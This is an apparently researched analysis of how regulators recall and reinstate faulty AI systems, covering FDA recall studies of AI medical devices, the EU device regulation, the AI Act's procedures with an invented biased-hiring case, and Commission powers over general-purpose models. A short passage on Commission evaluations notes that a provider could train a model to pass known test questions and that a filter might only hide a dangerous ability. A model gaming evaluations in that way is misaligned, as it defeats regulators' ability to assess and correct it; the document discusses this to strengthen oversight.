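For the changes it covers, a plan avoids the open-ended standard that Cruise faced in California, because the maker and the regulator agree on the tests while nobody is under pressure to get a product back on sale. The tests can also check the whole program, not just the part that failed. The FDA could build on this by asking makers to include likely emergency fixes in their plans, such as switching off one function or returning to an earlier version, along with the tests that would follow.

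### How often makers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109, and delays or loss of function caused 44. The rest mostly involved physical or biochemical hazards.

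The recalls tended to come early. Makers started 79 of the 182 within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices were new in 2024, so the data could show only their early recalls, which may exaggerate the pattern. But Lee and colleagues, using a method that allows for short follow-up, estimated that 3.4% of devices would have had a recall after one year and 8.2% after five. About two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years would have had their first recall in year one, so recalls do seem to be concentrated early.

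Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (no test on patient data or in a trial with patients) had odds of recall 2.8 times those of other devices, after adjustment for medical specialty, type of company and period of clearance. The odds for devices from publicly traded companies were 5.9 times those for devices from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. These companies' devices may also have more users, who find and report more faults, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

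Of the 182 recalls, 108 were unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. This is poor evidence that the faults remained, because GAO found that the FDA often leaves a recall open long after the maker has finished. The study also left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, so it may have missed some faults that makers fixed quietly.

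Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a different sample and method in a follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They tracked 903 devices until the end of August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of programs sold on their own.

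Ren and colleagues also found a higher recall rate among devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than among devices with one (2.6%). The difference became much less certain once they accounted for other features of the devices. Missing information about clinical studies then raised the estimated risk of recall by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to an increase of more than 250%. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that poorly tested devices have more recalls, but they do not establish how many recalls better testing would prevent.

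Makers attribute recalls of AI devices to the original design of the software far more often than to later changes. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that software design was the recorded cause of 68 of 162 such recalls (42%), compared with only 7% of recalls among 510(k) devices in general. Makers attributed just seven of the 162 to a change in the software or to poor control of changes. In another 37, almost a quarter, the maker was still investigating the cause, and without knowing the cause it is hard to show that the fault has been fixed.

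AI medical devices are often recalled for faults that a conventional program could also have. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributed 85 of the recalls to software. Examples include wrong doses of medicine and scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. A test could show fairly clearly that such a bug has been fixed. It is harder to show that a model no longer misjudges a certain kind of patient, because the tester needs enough of those patients to measure the error rate.

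### Lifting a measure in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the maker has less freedom when starting a repair and a clearer right once it is finished. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must certify all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. National authorities enforce the rules once devices are on the market, and the AI Act adds parallel duties for AI in medical devices.

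Under Article 87, a maker normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The maker must also report a *field safety corrective action*, the regulation's term for a step that prevents or reduces the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. Except in urgent cases, it must report the step before taking it, whereas a US maker has until ten working days after starting it.

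Article 89 requires the maker to investigate the incident and send the authority a final report with its conclusions. The maker must also send users a field safety notice. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 such notices, covering 39 of the 903 AI devices they studied. Makers had recalled 28% of the devices that appeared only in these notices and 17% of those that appeared only in the FDA's database of incident reports. The groups are small, but a US regulator that read European notices might learn of some faults sooner.

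If a national authority finds that a device presents an unacceptable risk, Article 95 says it must require the maker to correct the problem. Depending on the risk, the authority can also order the maker to restrict sales, withdraw the device or recall it. If the maker does not do enough in time, the authority can impose these measures itself, and other member states and the European Commission then have two months to object. Article 98 allows a country to act on a potential risk as a precaution.

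Article 99 requires the authority to withdraw or amend its measure immediately once the maker demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action and that the device complies with the regulation. Unlike California's test for reinstating robotaxis, this test clearly covers the whole device, not only the repaired fault. A retrained triage program that now detects sepsis could still fail if it has become worse at recognising heart attacks.

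The maker still has to persuade the authority, and Article 99 does not specify what kind of test or how much data would count as a demonstration. It also sets no deadline for the authority to assess the maker's evidence. The word "immediately" applies only after the authority accepts that evidence.

A notified body can stop a device separately. Under Article 56, if a maker no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate unless the maker corrects the problem by a deadline. The response must be proportionate and include reasons. A maker could therefore have to satisfy two bodies, as a robotaxi company in California may. For higher-risk devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance, so it may have to assess the corrected version before the maker can release it.

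### When removing a device does more harm

Taking a device away can hurt the people it was helping, so US law limits mandatory recalls. The FDA may not order a recall of devices from individual patients, so it could not force anyone to give up an implant or a home monitor. It also may not order a recall from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would pose a greater health risk than leaving it in use. The FDA regulation makes an exception where the hospital can replace the device immediately with an equivalent one.

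These limits apply to the recall, which is the second stage of the procedure. The first stage is an order that must tell hospitals to stop using the device, and neither the statute nor the regulation contains a similar exception for it. Under the regulation, the FDA "may" issue this order, so it can hold back if stopping would be worse, but under the statute it "shall" issue the order once the threshold is met. The FDA could therefore tell an emergency department with no good substitute for a dangerous device to stop using it while still deciding whether removal was wise.

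The case against removing an implant is often strong because surgery carries its own risks. Only six of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied were implants, but makers had recalled two of them. If a maker can correct an implant's software remotely or during a clinic visit, the patient may not need an operation. GAO gives the example of an insulin pump that calculates doses from continuous glucose readings. A recall could involve correcting the pump's software or removing the pump, in which case the patient would need another safe way to take insulin.

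Software on a hospital's computers is easier to remove, but whether to remove it still depends on what would replace it. Suppose a thousand patients with sepsis pass through the forty hospitals. The faulty triage program ranks 60 of them too low. Nurses working without it would rank 90 too low, and nurses who use it but know about the fault would rank 40 too low. On these invented figures, the best immediate response is to leave the program running with a warning. If nurses working without it would rank only 30 too low, the hospitals should switch it off.

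A regulator would rarely have all three figures. The maker may know roughly how often its program fails, but it has little reason to measure how well nurses do without it. The factors the FDA lists for its health hazard evaluation concern only the device's danger, although staff may consider others. The maker's recall strategy should take into account the continued availability of essential products, which is more relevant but still isn't a comparison of outcomes with and without the program. Hospitals could help by recording how their staff perform during updates and outages, when the program is off anyway.

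A warning also tends to become less effective over time. Staff change, and people who see a program get most cases right may stop checking for the ones it gets wrong. One article that GAO reviewed described a pacemaker whose failures increased after the recall began, while patients and their doctors did not hear that the risk had grown. A regulator that leaves a faulty program in use could set a date when permission to use it ends unless the maker has shown that the warning is working. Lee and colleagues propose a similar rule for new devices, whose clearance would lapse if the maker did not supply confirming data.

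## Withdrawal and recall of AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives national authorities strong powers to take an AI system off the market, but unlike the EU's medical device law, it has no general rule requiring them to let a corrected system back on. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, so no authority has yet had to use these powers against a faulty hiring program or power-grid controller.

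### Recalls, serious incidents and high-risk systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text. Under Article 3, a withdrawal stops further supply of an AI system. A recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and can mean returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance of products, defines a recall only as getting a product back from its user. A provider can't take back a program that customers use over the internet, but switching off their accounts counts as a recall under the AI Act.

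The Act's definition of recall mentions only deployers, and someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. Read literally, the definition would not cover the recall of an app on a person's own phone. An authority might avoid this problem by relying on the 2019 regulation, whose definition covers consumers.

A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

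- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" narrows the second item. If an AI system blacks out a city and engineers restore the power the next day, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The blackout would still count as a serious incident if it killed someone or badly damaged property. The European Commission had to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft for consultation that September.

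Most of the Act's rules for stopping AI systems concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams or managing the electricity supply. Cars and aircraft are largely outside the Act and stay under their own laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group.

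A system with an Annex III use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgment first, and must document it and register the system. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as a program that ranks job applicants by analysing their personal data.

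### A biased hiring program in 2028

Suppose an Austrian firm starts selling a program that ranks job applicants in mid-December 2027, just after the new duties begin. Employers in Austria and Germany use it through the firm's servers. On Monday 10 January 2028, an employer in Cologne notices that the program puts applicants who have taken parental leave near the bottom, whatever their qualifications. Most of these applicants are women, so this may be unlawful sex discrimination.

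Article 26 requires the employer to suspend its use of the program and inform the firm and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to consider that using the program as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, even without proof. The suspension covers only that employer's use, so the other employers may go on ranking applicants with the program until someone tells them about the problem.

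Article 20 imposes a separate duty on the firm. If it has reason to consider that the program breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the program, "as appropriate", and the firm chooses which. It must also warn its customers and investigate the cause with the employer that reported the problem. A breach of the Act triggers this duty, not the harm itself, but the two will often coincide. In this case the firm may have breached Article 10 by failing to look for likely bias in its training data.

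The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting the incident to the authority of the country where it happened:

| Kind of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the firm must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the program and the harm. The period starts when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The firm could therefore have less time to report if the employer is slow to call. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of the law that harms people in at least two EU countries besides the one where it originated. The Austrian program affects people in only one other country, so the firm has until 25 January. If the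 firm had also sold the program in France, it might have had to report by 12 January. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Until the firm has informed the authorities, it may not alter the program during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the duty to correct the fault immediately, but the firm can manage this because it only has to give notice and doesn't need permission. It can disable the program, keep an untouched copy and repair another. Preserving the evidence is harder if the program keeps learning from new applications, since the version that produced the bad rankings may no longer exist. The firm and the employers must keep the program's logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

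The German authority then has two ways to act. If the risk is serious, Article 73 gives it seven days from the report to take appropriate measures under the 2019 regulation, which may include a recall or a ban on sales. That regulation defines a serious risk as one that requires rapid intervention. A biased hiring program doesn't clearly qualify, although it may keep more people from getting a job every week it is used.

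The other way is the procedure in Article 79. The authority evaluates the AI system and, if it finds a breach, orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period. The firm gets at most 15 working days, or less if another product law sets a shorter period. The authority has no deadline for finishing its evaluation, and it must normally give the firm at least ten working days to comment before issuing the order.

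With invented dates for the authority's own steps, the case could run like this:

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The employer suspends its use and informs the firm and the authority |
| 25 January | Last day for the firm's report |
| 1 February | Last day for urgent measures, if the report arrived on 25 January |
| 14 February | The authority finishes its evaluation and asks the firm to comment |
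| 28 February | The ten working days for comments end |
| 1 March | The authority orders the firm to correct the program |
| 22 March | Latest deadline that the order can set |

If the firm denies there is a fault and the authority doesn't treat the case as urgent, other employers could keep using the program for more than ten weeks. The Act depends heavily on the firm and the deployers to stop a system quickly. That works for the employer in Cologne, which found the pattern itself, but an employer that sees only its own short list of applicants may never notice it.

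### How one country's ban spreads

If the firm doesn't take adequate corrective action by 22 March, the German authority must take provisional measures. It can restrict or ban the program in Germany, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

A national authority's measures against an AI system are provisional but have no end date. Under Article 79, a measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor any other country's authority objects within three months. The other authorities must then take suitable restrictive measures too. One authority's decision can therefore become an EU-wide ban even if no one else has examined the system.

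If the Austrian authority objects, or the Commission thinks the German measure breaks EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the German authority and the firm. The Commission has six months from the German notification to decide. For a measure notified on 24 March, objections would be due by 24 June and the decision by 24 September. These periods shrink to 30 and 60 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. Article 81 does not suspend the German measure in the meantime.

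If the Commission finds Germany's measure justified, every member state must restrict the program. If not, Germany must withdraw the measure. The Commission reviews whether Germany was right to act, not whether the firm has since repaired the program, so a firm that finished its repair in April would gain nothing from a September ruling that the March ban was justified.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for such a dispute. For logs from 10 January, it would end in July, more than two months before the Commission's deadline. It would be prudent for a firm to keep the logs longer and for an authority to copy them early.

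### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

A high-risk system can meet every requirement in the Act and still endanger people. Suppose a program that balances the load on a power grid has passed its assessment and works as designed. During a heat wave, it cuts power to the district that uses the most electricity, which has several care homes. The designers never considered who lived there, and the Act did not clearly require them to.

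Article 82 covers high-risk AI systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The market surveillance authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It can then require the provider to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The provider can't avoid the order by showing that the system complies, because Article 82 applies only to compliant systems.

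This makes Article 82 useful for faults that nobody foresaw, but it leaves the provider unsure what its repair must achieve. A provider that has broken a rule can check its repair against that rule. The grid operator's supplier would instead have to show that the program no longer puts people in care homes at risk, and the Act doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. One authority could reasonably accept a list of protected districts backed by simulations of past heat waves, while another might want a full summer of supervised use.

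Article 83 has a simpler procedure for paperwork faults, such as a missing CE marking (the label by which a provider declares that a product meets EU rules). The authority tells the provider to fix the fault and can restrict, withdraw or recall the system if the provider doesn't. It is easy to check whether a fault of this kind has been fixed.

### Is there a duty to lift a ban?

In the Act's procedures for dangerous systems, the only express duty to withdraw a measure against a system is in Article 81, and it applies only when the Commission finds the measure unjustified. The procedures do not provide a way for a firm that has repaired its system to apply for reinstatement, and they set no standard of proof or deadline for a reply.

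The 2019 regulation doesn't fill the gap. Authorities must tell the Commission when they change or withdraw a measure taken against a serious risk, but the regulation doesn't specify when they must withdraw one. Authorities must also have a procedure for verifying that a firm has taken the corrective action they required. Like the FDA's effectiveness check, this procedure may show only that the firm made the change, not that the change worked.

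If customs officers hold an imported product at the border, they must release it unless the market surveillance authority asks them within four working days to keep holding it, provided the other formalities are complete. This gives importers more protection than firms whose products are already banned, which have no similar deadline to rely on. Under the regulation, release does not prove that the product complies.

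The EU's 2008 law on market surveillance contained a broader rule, which required authorities to withdraw or amend a measure promptly once the firm demonstrated that it had taken effective action. The 2019 regulation that replaced that part of the law has no equivalent sentence, though the device regulation still has one.

A firm could still argue that the authority has an unwritten duty to lift the ban. Under Article 14 of the 2019 regulation, an authority can ban a product if the firm fails to correct it, or if the breach or the risk "persists", and it must act proportionately. The firm would argue that once it has ended the breach and removed the risk, there is no longer a ground for the ban. A court would probably agree, because an authority that kept a safe product off the market indefinitely would struggle to justify that as proportionate. But the firm would first have to convince someone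 that the product was safe, and the ban would stay in place in the meantime.

Authorities could do a lot to fix this without a change in the law. Article 16 of the 2019 regulation lets them set "prior conditions" for supplying a product that is dangerous only in certain circumstances or to certain users. The German authority could order the Austrian firm to test its corrected program on several thousand old applications, in pairs that differ only in whether the person took parental leave. Sales could resume if the program ranked the two applications in each pair about equally. The firm would know what it had to prove, and if the authority published the result, other applicants could see how the program had performed.

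Authorities must also take "due account" of test reports from accredited bodies, so a firm that pays for an outside test has some assurance that the authority will consider the results. If documents are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has infringed fundamental rights, the national body responsible for those rights can ask the authority to organise technical tests. That power is for finding infringements, but it could also help in deciding whether a system can return to the market if the same body doubted that the repair had worked.

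A ban that has spread to other countries is harder to undo. Once an authority in one member state decides that a product is non-compliant, the 2019 regulation generally requires authorities in the other member states to presume the same. It does not require them to presume that the product is compliant if the first authority reverses its decision. If Germany lifted its ban, the Austrian firm might still have to persuade the authorities in other countries one by one.

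Some systems return to the market or to use without an authority's involvement. If an importer or distributor has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it may not supply the system until someone has brought it into conformity. The distributor judges whether the provider has met this condition, mostly from what the provider tells it. Article 26 doesn't specify when a deployer that suspended its own use may start again. Presumably the employer in Cologne may do so once it no longer has reason to think the program is risky, though it may have little evidence beyond a message from the firm.

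### When a repair needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if only existing customers will use the changed system. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a test before a repaired system returns to use.

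A change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Repairs are often meant to make a non-compliant system compliant, so if the compliance condition is read literally, almost any unplanned repair of a breach would need a new assessment. A narrower reading would count only changes that cast doubt on whether the system complies. The literal reading is stricter than the FDA's approach to repairs that restore a device's cleared specification.

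Under either reading, the Austrian firm would probably need a new assessment if it retrained its program on different data, because retraining could change how the program ranks everyone. It probably wouldn't need one if it went back to an earlier version that had passed its assessment and didn't have the fault.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in its technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans, and neither helps much with unforeseen faults.

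The new assessment covers the whole system, so it should catch a retrained program that treats parents fairly but now marks down older applicants. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

But for a hiring program, as for nearly all the uses in Annex III, the firm carries out the assessment itself. Within that annex, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need a notified body, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying the relevant harmonised standards. For products in Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the law that covers the product, which often involves a notified body. The firm that sold the biased hiring program therefore decides whether its repair is a substantial modification, chooses the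 thresholds, runs the tests and signs the declaration that the new version complies.

The authority can check the result afterwards, and a firm that has just had a program banned has strong reason not to sign a careless declaration. But the firm missed the bias the first time under the same procedure. A second self-assessment is good evidence only if it includes a test the first one lacked, which the Act doesn't expressly require.

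As with medical devices, a notified body can also suspend or withdraw a system's certificate, so a provider may have to satisfy both that body and the market surveillance authority.

Deployers can also trigger the rule. If the employer in Cologne retrained the program on its own hiring records and this amounted to a substantial modification, the employer would become the provider of the new version and take on the provider's duties. The Austrian firm would generally have to tell the employer about known limitations and ways the program can fail. To avoid becoming the provider, an employer that wants to fix a bias may prefer to wait for the firm to do it.

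Article 46 provides a faster route for urgently needed systems. An authority can allow a high-risk system with an Annex III use into service in its own country before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or key infrastructure. The permission lasts only while the assessment is under way, and the Commission and other countries have 15 days to object. The repaired grid program could return this way if the grid were unstable without it. But the authority must first conclude that the program meets the Act's requirements, so it would have to do much of the assessment itself, and quickly.

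### Hearings and appeals

Article 18 of the 2019 regulation protects firms against careless orders. An authority must give the exact grounds for its order and tell the firm how and by when it can challenge the order under national law. In urgent cases the authority can issue an order before hearing the firm, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

That review is the closest thing a firm has to a guaranteed reconsideration of the ban. If the authority bans a system without a hearing and the firm shows three days later that it has already removed the fault, the authority must consider this. A firm that had its hearing before the order has no such right afterwards. It can ask the authority to lift the ban, and a written refusal would arguably count as a new decision that needs reasons and that the firm can challenge in court. If the authority doesn't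 answer, the firm's options depend on national law and may differ between Germany and Austria.

### Systems under the AI Office

Some systems fall under the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since the European Union's 2026 amendments, it has had sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is an example. It is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions, which apply to the first group, include products covered by Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and systems supplied by police forces. (The Commission's powers over the models themselves are separate.)

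If the Austrian firm had built its hiring program on its own general-purpose model, the German authority could not use Article 79 against it. The authority would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say what it intends to do. Four months is a long wait after a serious incident, but the firm would still have to report the incident directly to the AI Office, which could act on its own initiative.

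The AI Office has better tools for ending a case than national authorities do. Under Article 75b, a firm under investigation can offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the facts change or if the firm breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information. It must publish the decision, and it can fine a firm that breaks its commitments or charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

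Article 75b doesn't mention systems that are already off the market, but the AI Office could use it for them. A firm could commit to an independent test before relaunch, a limit on users for the first month and a report on any new incident. The public could then read the terms for the system's return, which California's orders to Cruise never provided. If the AI Office instead issues a formal finding of non-compliance, the firm must describe the measures it has taken, but the Act again has no rule on when the office must let the system back on the market. The firm can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

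### What authorities can use now

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the enforcement procedures on their original schedule:

| Rules | Date they start to apply |
|---|---|
| The original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Procedures for reporting incidents and stopping systems (Articles 73, 75 and 79 to 83) | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
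| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, including Articles 20 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Authorities therefore have a procedure for stopping systems but few rules to enforce with it. They can use Article 79 against a system that poses a risk and breaks a prohibition, or that breaks the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, an authority has been able to order an app off the market if its purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. It can't order a biased hiring program off the market for failing the high-risk requirements, because the provider doesn't have to meet them yet. Anti-discrimination and data protection law still apply to the program.

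Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, doesn't apply until later dates. The most natural reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

According to the amending regulation's recitals, the delay was partly due to late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities. An authority that is still hiring staff would struggle to evaluate a complicated model, and would find it even harder to judge a firm's evidence that a retrained version is safe.

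Even after the new dates, Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before then, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. The Act's prohibitions still apply to them. The recitals extend the exemption to new copies of the same model. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the Austrian firm had launched its program in November 2027 instead of December, it could have gone on selling it unchanged to private employers for years, and Articles 20, 26 and 79 would not have covered the bias.

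This discourages providers of older systems from redesigning them thoroughly after an incident. A small patch leaves the system outside the Act, while a thorough redesign triggers the full set of duties, including the conformity assessment. A firm that knows its system is biased may therefore choose the patch even if the redesign would work better.

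## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market, and to fine the company if it refuses. The EU AI Act has fairly detailed rules for investigating a model but almost none for allowing it back on the market.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

Suppose the triage firm had built its program on another company's general-purpose model, and that model caused the trouble with sepsis. A national authority could order the firm to correct or recall the program, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for the model, which might also be part of a tax adviser and a school tutor. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, the national authority could ask the Commission to act, and the triage firm could file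 a complaint.

Recalling the triage program would affect forty hospitals, but a Commission recall of the model would have wider effects because it would remove a component from every product built on the model, including products that had never harmed anyone.

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers whose models pose a *systemic risk* have more. The EU AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives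 examples that include chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that ranks sepsis patients too low probably wouldn't pose a systemic risk unless it made the same mistake in hospitals across Europe.

The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to be classified as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will.

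### From an incident report to an evaluation

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Unlike Article 73, it sets no deadline in days. The Act's definition of a serious incident is also poorly suited to models. If thieves copied a model's weights, the provider could argue that no system had malfunctioned and nobody had yet been harmed, though the theft might be more dangerous than most malfunctions.

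The AI Office prefers to hold informal technical discussions with providers first, which it calls a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power, under *Article 91*, is to request documents and information. The request must state what the Commission wants, why, by when, and what fines apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could therefore fine a provider that described only the first half of an incident, as Cruise did in California, even if the provider had broken no other rule.

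Article 92 lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt a test. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a general-purpose model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep the results reliable, because a provider that saw the test questions could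 train the model to pass them. After a repair, evaluators with access to the weights could also check whether training had removed a dangerous ability or a filter was only hiding it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert. These rules make a biased evaluation less likely, but they also leave fewer experts to choose from. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

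Before August, the Commission had to rely on cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported.

### A recall power without a threshold

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". Only one has a further condition:

| What the Commission can request | Further condition |
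|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Steps to mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to request a new safety filter than to request that the model be taken off the market. It is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted that. Christoph treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme step in an escalating series, which fits the structure of the powers better.

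The words "necessary and appropriate" may largely make up for the missing threshold. Withdrawing a model is not necessary if a filter would remove the danger, so the Commission would usually have to explain why a filter was not enough. An evaluation is the obvious way to find out, and a court would probably expect something of this kind. But the literal reading could matter in an emergency, when the Commission has good evidence from an incident and an evaluation would take weeks.

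The power in the first row also has a gap, because it applies only to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign companies to appoint an EU representative. Article 55 separately requires providers to assess systemic risks and protect their models from theft. If a provider breached Article 55 by neglecting its security, the Commission could not use the first power to request an improvement. It would have to evaluate the model first, go straight to restricting it, or seek a fine.

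It is also unclear what recalling a model means. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, and its definition of recall covers systems that deployers already have. A model's direct customers are often firms that build products on it, and those firms are not deployers unless they use the products themselves. The Commission could apply the definitions by analogy, but a request to "recall the model" without further detail would leave the provider unsure whether to cut off existing customers at once or give them time to switch, and whether to recall older versions too.

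### What it costs to refuse

A request to withdraw a model is in effect an order to stop, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Future of Life Institute traces the duty to comply to Article 53, which contains a general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

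But fining is slow, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft regulation allowed only 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The model may stay on sale throughout if the provider refuses to withdraw it.

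Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but it only gives the Commission a power to impose fines. The Commission therefore probably could not charge a provider for each day it kept a model on the market, as it can with some AI systems. A rich company might keep selling its best model if it expected the income to exceed a single capped fine.

A provider that disputes a request may want a court to rule on it before risking a fine. Under the Act's recitals, the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*), but Article 93 uses the word "decision" only for commitments, so the Commission could argue that a request is not a decision. EU courts generally look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, so a provider could probably challenge the request directly.

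### Stopping a model in an emergency

The implementing regulation appears to let the Commission stop a model's supply immediately. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and does not have to evaluate the model or wait 21 days for a reply.

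The main weakness of this power is its legal basis. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules on conducting evaluations, and on procedure and safeguards in cases that may end in a fine. Blocking a model does not clearly fall under either. A provider could ask the Court of Justice to set the power aside because the Commission gave it to itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only speeds this up. That argument has some force, but the regulation goes further than Article 93 by letting the Commission order a restriction rather than request one.

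Even if the power is valid, Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to argue that the provider had failed to comply with a measure under Article 93 or had infringed the Act.

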